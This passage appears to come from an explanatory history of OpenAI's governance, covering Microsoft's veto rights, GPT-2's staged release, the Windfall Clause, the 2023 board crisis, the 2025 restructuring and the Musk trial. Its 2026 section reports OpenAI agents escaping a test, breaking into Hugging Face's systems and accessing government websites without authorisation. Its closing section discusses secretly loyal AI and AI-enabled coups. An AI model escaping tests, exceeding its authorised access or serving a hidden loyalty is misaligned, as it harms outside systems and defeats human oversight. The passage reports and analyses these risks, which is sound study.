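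According to court documents reported by GeekWire, Microsoft also got an option to invest a second billion, a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology, and approval rights over "Major Decisions". These included changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Such decisions needed the consent of limited partners who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of it, so it could veto them. Musk's side picked these exhibits to support his case, so they are a partial record of how the companies dealt with each other, but that doesn't change the terms of the contract.

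Microsoft could not appoint the board or tell OpenAI what to build, but it could block the nonprofit from restructuring its own company. The Charter promised that OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to AGI, and in March it had said it was willing to merge with such a rival even if OpenAI's investors got nothing. From July such a merger needed Microsoft's approval. Every investor had agreed that the Charter came first, but it is unclear whether that agreement would have overridden Microsoft's veto.

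Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote in June 2019 that he had become "very, very worried" when he compared Microsoft's ability to train models with Google's. A year earlier he had been sceptical of OpenAI's plans and wondered whether its big donors knew about them. He could not imagine that they had funded an open project to gather talent so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

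The money did not last. Within three months of the deal, Altman said OpenAI would probably need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised" (Vanian, 2019). OpenAI had said in July 2019 that building a product would mean changing its focus, but by 2020 it needed to show investors some revenue, so it built one. In February 2021, while negotiating the next investment, Altman told Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Microsoft agreed that March to invest up to $2 billion more, which neither company made public until 2023. In 2022, according to notes by Mira Murati, then a vice president, the most-cited goal inside OpenAI was $100 million in revenue, which Altman had told staff they must reach to justify Microsoft's next investment. The nonprofit had kept formal control, but its company depended on a single investor, Microsoft, to keep operating.

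### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

OpenAI made its first clear break with openness on 14 February 2019, a month before the new company, when it announced GPT-2. OpenAI had trained this language model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (or weights), to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening, the model could continue for several coherent paragraphs, though a good result usually took a few tries and it sometimes described impossible things, such as fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would publish a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withhold the full model's weights, training code and data.

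OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It quoted the Charter's prediction that safety concerns would reduce its publishing. It called withholding the model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

OpenAI conceded in the announcement that others could build the same model. It hoped that a delay would limit how many organisations did so at first and give researchers time to discuss what they should publish. But withholding a model that others can rebuild mainly keeps it from people who can't afford to rebuild it, at least until someone publishes a copy. Outside researchers also couldn't check OpenAI's claims about the full model.

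The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, ran essays for and against OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* called the decision the end of OpenAI's "love affair with open source". *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended it. In response to people who compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, it argued that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), from the machine-learning group fast.ai, argued for release because that side had received little careful thought, but declined to say which choice was right.

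In May OpenAI replaced its refusal with a "staged release". It published a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement. Meanwhile, four universities and institutes studied the larger versions under special agreements. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, says that one group of students published a similar model during those months, partly to prove it was feasible. A student in Munich had planned to do the same but changed his mind after talking to researchers. The report adds that other laboratories held back their own larger models.

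When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of text from each version of the model. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, slightly above the 6.72 of the version already public, so releasing it seemed to add little risk. A team at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, showing that extremists could do the same. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but OpenAI considered it too unreliable to use alone.

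This record fits two accounts. GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, in which case OpenAI was needlessly secretive, or the delay may have given people time to prepare. Nobody released a comparable model without delay in February, so we cannot tell from this episode which account is right. The monitoring was also limited. Solaiman and colleagues mostly watched public forums, where the people who discussed misuse showed little technical skill, and they acknowledged that state-backed groups were much harder to observe.

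### Structured access

OpenAI treated GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, differently. From June 2020, customers could send text through an online interface and get the model's continuation back, while the weights stayed on servers. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) turned this practice into a general proposal. A model is both information, which people can copy and alter, and a tool, which they can use. The paper proposes letting people use the tool without giving them the information, much as a keycard opens only certain rooms in a building.

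Shevlane argues that publishing some of the information and withholding the rest cannot separate good uses from bad. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users either got no text or found a substitute for the missing code and could then do anything with the model. For similar reasons, he does not count the release of GPT-2 as structured access. The smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless tasks, and anyone who downloaded one could retrain it.

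Structured access needs two layers of control. The first determines who may use the model and for what. OpenAI allowed some uses of GPT-3, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and considered sensitive ones case by case. It could monitor customers, cut off those who broke the rules, and change the rules later. The second layer prevents users from changing the model or making their own copy, since the use controls wouldn't apply to a copy. The developer keeps the weights secret and may also limit how many queries each customer can make, because a rival could train an imitation on the answers. This second layer can fail quickly. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service in 2022, intending to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

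The arrangement shifts a good deal of power to the developer. Someone who has downloaded a model can keep using it after the developer changes its mind or goes bankrupt. A customer who uses it through an interface can lose the service, may have to use a new version she likes less, and is monitored by a company that may also be her competitor. Use controls also restrict only customers, so at Larch they would not restrain the twenty engineers with the passwords.

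Shevlane addresses this criticism. He suggests that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, and that a central repository could apply common standards to many developers' models. He also doubts that open release spreads power as much as people assume. It lets each user do as they like with the technology but gives them no say over how anyone else uses it. The weak also don't necessarily gain the most. For example, if handcuffs became widely available, the police would benefit most because they are allowed to use them. Similarly, employees cannot use workplace surveillance software to monitor their boss.

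These are good arguments against treating openness as a form of democracy, but they are a weaker defence of control by the developer, which customers faced in 2020. OpenAI wrote the rules for GPT-3. It had kept the model from the public partly to prevent misuse, but Shevlane acknowledges that commercial motives also partly explain the interface. That September the press reported that OpenAI had given Microsoft, its largest investor, an exclusive licence to GPT-3, and Musk called this "the opposite of open".

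### The Windfall Clause

OpenAI's profit cap applied only to OpenAI. In December 2019, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues proposed in *The Windfall Clause* that any AI developer could promise to donate part of any enormous profits it later made. The developer would make this promise before it had a serious prospect of such profits. The donations would benefit humanity broadly and above all help people harmed by AI, such as those who lost their jobs to it.

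The clause works like an income tax with rising rates, except that the brackets depend on the size of the world economy:

| Slice of annual profit, as a share of world output | Part of that slice the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when they assume world output will be $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. The company would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, a little under a tenth of its profit. If world output were $100 trillion, a company with $200 billion in profit would donate $1 billion, or 0.5% of its profit.

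A company might sign because it expects the promise to cost little. The paper assumes a 1% chance of the $5 trillion profit, discounts future payments at 10% a year, and estimates the expected cost at $649 million in present value, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. Those assumptions seem to give about $1 billion instead, which is still modest for a large company. The legal argument also rests on this low expected cost. American courts judge a corporate gift by what the directors could expect when they made it, and O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to stock options, which may cost little when a company grants them and be worth billions later.

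Both arguments weaken as the windfall becomes more likely. If the chance is 10%, the expected cost is ten times higher, and shareholders who have paid for a stake in an AI fortune have more reason to object. So the clause is easiest to sign for companies that will probably never owe anything. It would also attract companies that already meant to share, and a developer that wanted to keep all the profits could decline.

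The plan for enforcement is less developed. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about loopholes and creative accounting, and say that real monitoring and enforcement would take significant work to design. They also admit that the clause probably could not solve the problem of a company that deliberately broke its promise. A contract with a named recipient would at least give someone a reason to sue, which OpenAI's promise to humanity did not. But the clause applies only to profits, so a developer that spends all its revenue on data centres would owe nothing.

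A tax would bind even companies that refuse to sign the windfall clause. O'Keefe and colleagues allow that a tax might be better overall, but they note that the clause needs only the consent of individual companies and could send money across borders, which most taxes do not. *Democratising AI* (2023) listed the clause among ways to share AI profits, as a middle course where taxes might fall short. The paper still described it as a proposal in March 2023, and it is uncertain whether any developer has adopted it since. OpenAI's cap was the closest prominent example, and it was stricter in one respect because the nonprofit was to receive everything above the caps rather than at most half.

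Even a company that kept its promise would remain very powerful. If its annual profit equaled a tenth of world output, it would donate about 18% of that profit and keep more than 8% of world output. It would also keep the weights, the engineers and the right to choose its customers. Recipients could not remove a director or inspect the model, and if they came to depend on the payments, they might hesitate to support a government that challenged the company. A public fund that owned voting shares would at least help choose the board.

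## 2023 to 2026: the nonprofit's control of OpenAI is tested

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Microsoft then agreed to invest about $10 billion more in cash and computing credits, and by October 2023 OpenAI was valued at about $80 billion, making it one of the most valuable startups in the world. The nonprofit's board still had full legal authority over the business. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, but it had to take him back within five days.

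### Five days in November 2023

The board had six members at the time. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for the company. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Three other directors had left earlier that year, so Sutskever and the three outsiders now made a majority. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority remove any director by written consent, without a meeting or a warning. The nonprofit had no shareholders who could overrule the board, and Microsoft had no seat on it.

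On Friday 17 November these four directors dismissed Altman and removed him from the board. They told him a few minutes beforehand and gave Microsoft little notice. In their public statement, they accused him of not being "consistently candid in his communications" with the board, but gave no example.

Toner gave some examples six months later. She said Altman had not told the board in advance about ChatGPT or disclosed that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In April 2026 *The New Yorker* described a dossier of about 70 pages, compiled by Sutskever and others at the board's request, that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Employees had seen none of this when they had to choose sides that weekend.

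By Monday 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees had sided with Altman and signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it and apologised for his part in Altman's dismissal. The threat was credible because Microsoft had just hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team and, according to the letter, had promised a job to everyone at OpenAI. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology and owned the data centres where its models ran, so the staff could have resumed much of their work there.

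Many employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale might have collapsed along with the company. Thrive and other investors pressed for Altman's return. The board struggled to find a successor. Two candidates reportedly declined before Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch, accepted. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected talks about a possible merger.

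Altman returned on 22 November. D'Angelo stayed on the board, but Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left it. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined the board. Altman agreed to stay off the board for the time being and to accept an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale.

The directors had every legal power they needed, although the usual lesson is that nonprofit control failed. They owed their first duty to OpenAI's mission, so they could lawfully make a decision that cost investors billions. But they could not make employees work for a replacement chief executive. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever had warned Musk that a founder's resignation would mean little once the company was on track to AGI, but in 2023 the threat of 745 resignations mattered more than the bylaws. Staff who refuse to cooperate usually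 limit the power of whoever is in charge, but here they protected the chief executive from the only body that could remove him.

Another reading is that this board used its power badly. WilmerHale reported in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". According to OpenAI's summary, the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting him answer their concerns. OpenAI commissioned the review and never released a written report, so outsiders can't check its reasoning.

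Sutskever's own testimony supports the criticism, however. In October 2025, he testified under oath for Musk's lawsuit that for at least a year he had considered removing Altman, that most of the screenshots in his memo came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced. He also recalled Toner saying that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. In their letter, the employees had complained about a similar remark and said that the directors had never given written evidence for their allegations.

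A better-prepared board would have had evidence ready to show the staff, a successor who had already agreed to serve, and an understanding with Microsoft. That might have persuaded enough employees to stay. But the board would still have been asking them to risk a fortune to support the charity's judgment, and Microsoft would still have gained from hiring them. The board lost quickly because of its mistakes, but almost everyone the company depended on had an interest in its losing regardless of those mistakes.

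### The plan to end nonprofit control

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors who could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not change its structure within two years. That December OpenAI announced a plan for a public benefit corporation to run the business. The nonprofit would give up its control and its claim on profits above the caps in exchange for ordinary shares. It would then hire its own staff and fund charitable work in areas such as health and education.

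The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI had incorporated, and California, where it operated, could both sue to stop the conversion to a for-profit company. Delaware opened a review as soon as the plan appeared in the press. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025) reports that California asked OpenAI how it intended to move assets out of the charity. A charity must get fair value for what it gives up, so everyone involved had to put a price on the right to direct a company that might build AGI, a right that nobody had sold before.

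In February 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Earlier press reports had suggested that the nonprofit might get about a quarter of the new company, a stake worth about $39 billion at the October 2024 valuation of $157 billion. The board unanimously rejected Musk's offer, and it had reason to distrust a bid from a competitor who was suing it. Musk's lawyers said he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI stopped the conversion. Even so, if the nonprofit gave up control for $39 billion, it would have to explain why it accepted so much less than Musk had offered.

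The nonprofit eventually received shares worth about $130 billion, or 26% of a company that investors by then valued at about $500 billion. If the early reports were right, Musk's bid barely changed that percentage, so his tactic had less effect than the dollar amount suggests. The nonprofit gained from the rise in the company's value, and it also kept the control that Musk had tried to buy.

Some critics argued that no price would have made the conversion acceptable. In April 2025 twelve former employees asked to support Musk's case in court, saying that OpenAI had used the nonprofit's control to recruit people like them. The same month, other former employees joined law professors and AI researchers in an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, which urged the attorneys general to block the conversion. Their legal argument was that the nonprofit existed to make sure that AGI benefited humanity,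 and that it could not do this by funding hospitals while somebody else controlled the AGI. Similarly, a charity founded to protect a forest would abandon its purpose if it sold the forest to loggers, even if it got a fair price and gave the money to schools.

Nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations separately petitioned California to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. Its need for money gave the company a stronger case. A nonprofit has little influence over AGI if the company it controls can't afford to train frontier models, and OpenAI's investors wanted shares without a cap on returns.

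On 5 May 2025, ten days before it sent that response, OpenAI abandoned the part of the plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. The company would still become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. In the announcement, OpenAI said that many people in its early days had thought AI should be only in the hands of a few trusted people who could "handle it". It said it now wanted to put AGI directly into everyone's hands, which would take hundreds of billions of dollars of computing. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, later attributed the change to pressure from her office and from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

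### What the attorneys general secured

Bonta signed a memorandum with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, and Jennings issued a "statement of no objection" the next day. Both agreed, on conditions, not to oppose the deal, and neither asked a court to rule on it. In Delaware the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a charity, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Jennings, who was elected by the voters of one small state, was therefore negotiating on behalf of everyone in the world.

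The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. Their new relationship differs from the old one mainly in who receives the profits:

| | Before October 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the company's leaders | The nonprofit's board governed the business | The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them |
| Safety decisions | A committee of the nonprofit's board | The same committee, with an approval right written into a contract |
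| Ordinary profits | Investors and employees first, up to their caps | The Foundation shares in them from the start, with 26% of the equity at closing |
| Enormous profits | Everything above the caps | The same percentage as before, plus a warrant for more shares |

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, called Class N, regardless of how much of the company it owns. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), it has the "sole" power to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them. The word "sole" covers only appointment, so others may be able to remove a director too, but the Foundation would choose the replacement. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell the business or its material assets, or create most kinds of new shares with a vote on directors. It does not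 need that approval to raise money, sign computing contracts or choose a chief executive, which are matters for its board.

The Foundation's board may give up the Class N shares. It must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or weakens its right to appoint directors. Bonta's office can use that time to hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The office kept its right to go to court, but the memorandum gives it no veto. The memorandum also gives California regular meetings with senior people at both organisations, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

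The safety conditions go further than ordinary public benefit corporation law, which requires directors to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety or security questions. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to a model or halt its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

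OpenAI (2024) created the committee in May 2024, at first to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its members. He left within months, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. Kolter told the Associated Press that the 2025 agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* The agreements also backed those powers with a contract and required that California be notified before the Foundation changes them in any important way.

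### The money the Foundation gained and gave up

The new shares give the Foundation money in outcomes where the old claim would have paid nothing. Suppose the caps had allowed investors and employees to collect $1 trillion in total before the nonprofit received anything. (The real total is not public, and the caps reportedly rose by 20% a year from 2025.) The table compares this claim with a constant 26% of all payouts, ignoring the warrant:

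| Total paid out over the company's life | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Foundation's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

If *C* is the total that others could collect under the caps, the old claim is worth more once payouts exceed *C*/0.74, or about 1.35 times *C*. The Foundation is now better off than under the old claim if OpenAI becomes a very successful company, but much worse off if it earns the kind of fortune the caps were designed to share. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, defended the exchange as a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had owned most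 of the future profits and had been left with about a quarter of them, though he thought the 2024 plan would have been far worse.

The warrant returns some of what the Foundation gave up. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes it as a right to buy shares at a set price, which pays off if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If OpenAI settles the difference in shares, the Foundation would receive a fraction 1 − *K*/*P* of the shares the warrant covers, where *K* is the set price and *P* is the market price in 2040. The fraction would be about 9% if the price has risen elevenfold and half if it has risen twentyfold. The description doesn't give the number of shares covered, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the old claim the warrant replaces.

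When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft roughly 27%, and other investors and current and former employees 47%. On 31 March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money (OpenAI, 2026). If the company issued new shares for the whole amount and the Foundation bought none, the Foundation's stake would have fallen to about 22% (26% × 730/852). Parameter reported an unofficial table, circulated online, that lists the stake as 25.8%. The figures might differ because investors had committed some of the money without yet receiving shares, or the table may be wrong. The Foundation would appoint the same number of directors with either stake.

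The settlement weakened Microsoft's hold on OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, while OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's computing services. Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's models until 2032. It also keeps rights to the confidential methods behind them until 2030 or until someone verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes first.

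The Foundation is very rich on paper. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) summarizes a *New York Times* report on the Foundation's first tax filing since the restructuring. At the end of 2025, the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, making it the largest American charity by estimated assets. It started 2025 with about $14 million on hand and gave away about $41 million that year. Taylor has promised an initial $25 billion for health research and for protecting society against the risks of AI. The Foundation will probably have to sell shares to pay for this, which it can do without losing control of the company as long as it keeps the Class N shares.

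### Two boards with mostly the same members

The Foundation's powers are useful only if its directors are willing to oppose the company. In mid-2026 it had eight directors: Taylor, Altman, D'Angelo, Kolter, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. All except Kolter also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. The Foundation could dismiss that board, but seven of its eight directors would be removing themselves. Altman also helped choose the directors who decide whether he keeps his job.

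OpenAI justifies the overlap between the boards of the company and the Foundation as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". Directors who sit in the company's meetings do know more about its plans than a separate charity would, and the old board complained in 2023 that it had not been kept informed. But directors who have approved a product at the company are unlikely to overrule that decision at the Foundation.

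The attorneys general accepted most of the overlap between the nonprofit's and the company's boards. Kolter may not sit on the company's board, but he may attend all its meetings and receives all the information its directors get. A majority of the company's directors must be independent of management, but the company's board decides who counts as independent. Directors who serve on both boards must attend annual training, which the company's chief compliance officer helps provide, on their duty to the mission.

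Each state also required that, within a year, a second Foundation director not sit on the company's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He researches AI alignment, or how to make AI systems do what people intend. He may observe the company's board meetings but cannot vote. If no other seats have changed, seven of the Foundation's nine directors now also sit on the company's board.

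Christiano's appointment seems to meet Delaware's condition that two directors serve only on the Foundation's board. California's wording is narrower. It requires "at least one current NFP director" (a director of the nonprofit) in addition to Kolter, and Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed. The Foundation linked his appointment to its commitments in general but did not say whether it satisfied California's condition.

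In November 2023, the nonprofit tried to impose its values on the business. Robert Weissman, who leads the consumer group Public Citizen, overlooked that attempt when he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values. His objection applies better to later boards. Orson Aguilar, who helped lead a coalition of Californian nonprofits against the conversion, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the Foundation was just "a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". OpenAI's lawyers had meanwhile subpoenaed some of its nonprofit critics as part of the litigation with Musk.

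### The Musk trial

Musk had sued in 2024, and the case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in April 2026. He alleged that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, a legal duty to use his donations for the purpose he gave them for. He also alleged that Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft had helped with the breach. Musk, who had given about $38 million, asked for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal, and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring.

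The trial lasted three weeks. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that two legal scholars, John Coates of Harvard and Daniel Hemel of New York University, testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit company OpenAI had set up with Microsoft as its partner. Coates estimated that the company was worth around $200 billion to the nonprofit. His estimate is strong evidence that the charity had grown rich, but it doesn't settle the former employees' complaint, which was about who would control AGI. Musk's side attacked Altman's honesty, while Altman and OpenAI's lawyers said Musk had wanted control for himself.

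On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the charitable trust claim and two years to bring the enrichment claim, as The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* explains. Because he filed in August 2024, he had to rely on harm that came after August 2021 for the trust claim and after August 2022 for the enrichment claim. The cut-off for the claim against Microsoft, which he added later, was November 2021. Musk said he understood only in 2023 what OpenAI was becoming. OpenAI replied that someone so close to its early history should have known sooner.

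The jury was advisory, so its finding that the plaintiff had sued too late did not bind the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, but she accepted it at once and dismissed the claims. The restructuring stands because of that dismissal and because the two attorneys general chose not to oppose it. Neither the court nor the attorneys general decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises to donors or whether the founders had enriched themselves improperly, and California's memorandum expressly leaves other cases unaffected.

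Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. That summer, his company xAI was pursuing a separate appeal against the dismissal of its claim that OpenAI had stolen trade secrets about data centres, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The article mentions Musk's appeal in the charity case only as something he had vowed to file. Even if he wins that appeal, the court would probably decide only whether he sued in time, leaving the rest to a new trial.

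### The safety committee in 2026

The incidents of 2026 gave the Foundation occasions to use its powers. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In September, OpenAI disclosed that agents had gone beyond their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation, and it paused training of its most advanced models. A few days later it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the concerns to OpenAI's researchers.

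Neither account mentions the Foundation or its committee. Kolter and his colleagues may have insisted on the delay in private, or they may have reviewed a decision that the company's managers had already made. In late 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. The public therefore cannot tell whether the committee is active. Even if it did insist on delaying GPT-6.1 Astra, that would be weak evidence of its independence, since the company's own safety staff also wanted the delay. The committee would show its independence only by stopping a model that the managers and investors wanted to sell.

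The committee's clearest power is also over releases, but a model can do harm before its release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. The committee oversees the development of models as well as their deployment, and it can require "mitigation measures", which might include halting a training run or a test. But the agreements explicitly mention only halting releases, and the committee would have to learn of the danger from the company in time to act.

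The Foundation's most visible response was to appoint Christiano to the board and the committee. He had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, and the Foundation described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. He kept his job as an adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models. However, he agreed to take no part there in matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluation, so the government lost one of its most experienced evaluators.

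## 2025: how AI could let a small group seize or keep power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) concludes that once leaders no longer need staff, or armies no longer need soldiers, a small group or even one person could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. Today, staff can resist the people in charge by refusing to work. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, almost all the staff threatened to leave, and the board gave way because the company could not run without them.

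Their report, published in April 2025, concerns AI systems that outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. AI was far from able to do this at the time. The report estimates how large an AI workforce might be, though not how many leaders would want to seize power. By 2030 the biggest AI company might be able to perform about 10²³ operations a second, while estimates for a human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between a million (10²³/10¹⁷) and 10 billion (10²³/10¹³) copies of an expert, day and night. The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation a brain performs, but even a million experts would be far more than any AI company employs.

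### Why rulers have needed other people

Rulers depend on the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers. The leaders of the more than 200 coups that succeeded between 1950 and 2010 also had to find people willing to take part. Davidson and colleagues note that coup attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) describes a related view, that democracy flourished in the twentieth century because the technology of the time favoured economies and governments in which many people held power.

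Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out a formal account of this dependence, called selectorate theory, in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. It might be half the voters in a democracy, or a few hundred generals and party bosses in a dictatorship. Leaders can reward supporters privately, with money or jobs, or provide public goods that everyone enjoys, such as clean water. The size of the winning coalition drives this choice, according to the summary of the theory in *The Veto Variable* (2026).

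Suppose a country of 10 million people gives its ruler $20 billion a year. Each supporter will back a rival unless they receive benefits worth $5,000 a year. A health service would cost $4 billion a year and be worth $2,000 a year to every citizen, including supporters, so a ruler who provides it owes each supporter only $3,000 more in cash. A ruler who has *W* supporters pays $4 billion + $3,000*W* with the service and $5,000*W* without it. The service is cheaper only if the ruler has more than 2 million supporters.

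| Supporters the ruler needs | Cost with the health service | Cost without it | Left over after the cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | $13 billion | $15 billion | $7 billion |
| 1 million | $7 billion | $5 billion | $15 billion |
| 10,000 | $4.03 billion | $50 million | $19.95 billion |
| 10 | Just over $4 billion | $50,000 | Almost $20 billion |

The health service is worth $20 billion a year to the population, five times what it costs, yet a ruler who needs only a million supporters saves money by closing it. (In the full theory the $5,000 is not fixed. It depends on what a rival could credibly offer, and supporters who are easy to replace settle for less.)

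No ruler can currently reach the last row, because ten people cannot police a country, but ten might be enough with automated soldiers and officials. The example also holds revenue constant, while AI could multiply it. A ruler with $20 trillion a year could fund the health service with 0.02% of that revenue, and might do it out of mild goodwill. Citizens would then be healthy, but they could not insist on the service if the ruler or a successor lost interest.

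### Three ways to do without them

Davidson and colleagues identify three developments that would raise the risk of a coup. One is an AI workforce that is "singularly loyal" to a leader, meaning that its developers have trained it to put that person's instructions first. They could do this openly, because a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and it may sound proper for military robots to obey the president. Today's military AI only follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. If robots replace the operators too, that responsibility must be reassigned. Designers could train the robots to refuse illegal orders, but it is hard to specify what they should do when a president and a court disagree about what is legal, and commanders may not trust a machine to decide. In a war, a government might deploy the robots before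 this is settled.

Another is secret loyalty, an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one person or group against its stated purpose. The head of an AI company might order obedient AI researchers to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models, which would build it into the generation after that. Eventually, an army might buy robots that those models had designed. The army would test the robots before deploying them, but the AI systems that built them would have worked hard to make them pass.

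The third is exclusive access to the strongest systems. If everyone had them, ambitious people could keep one another in check. But the cost of training may leave only a few developers, and fewer people at each developer may have access as AI replaces researchers. A chief executive could demand an unmonitored version of the model, arguing that it would save time. Outsiders might not know how capable it was, because when the report appeared, no rule required companies to disclose the abilities of models they used only internally.

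These developments would help different people in different ways:

| | Head of an AI company | Head of state | Military officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly loyal AI workforce | Replaces engineers who might refuse an order or talk to the press | Replaces officials and soldiers who might refuse an illegal order | Commands automated units that obey the officer whatever the law requires |
| Secret loyalty | Plants it in models that governments and armies later buy | Might have it planted, but can often demand obedience openly | Would probably need help from the supplier |
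| Exclusive access | Designs weapons or hacks military systems before anyone else can | Keeps the best tools for strategy and hacking on grounds of national security | Uses hacking tools that only a few officers have clearance to use |

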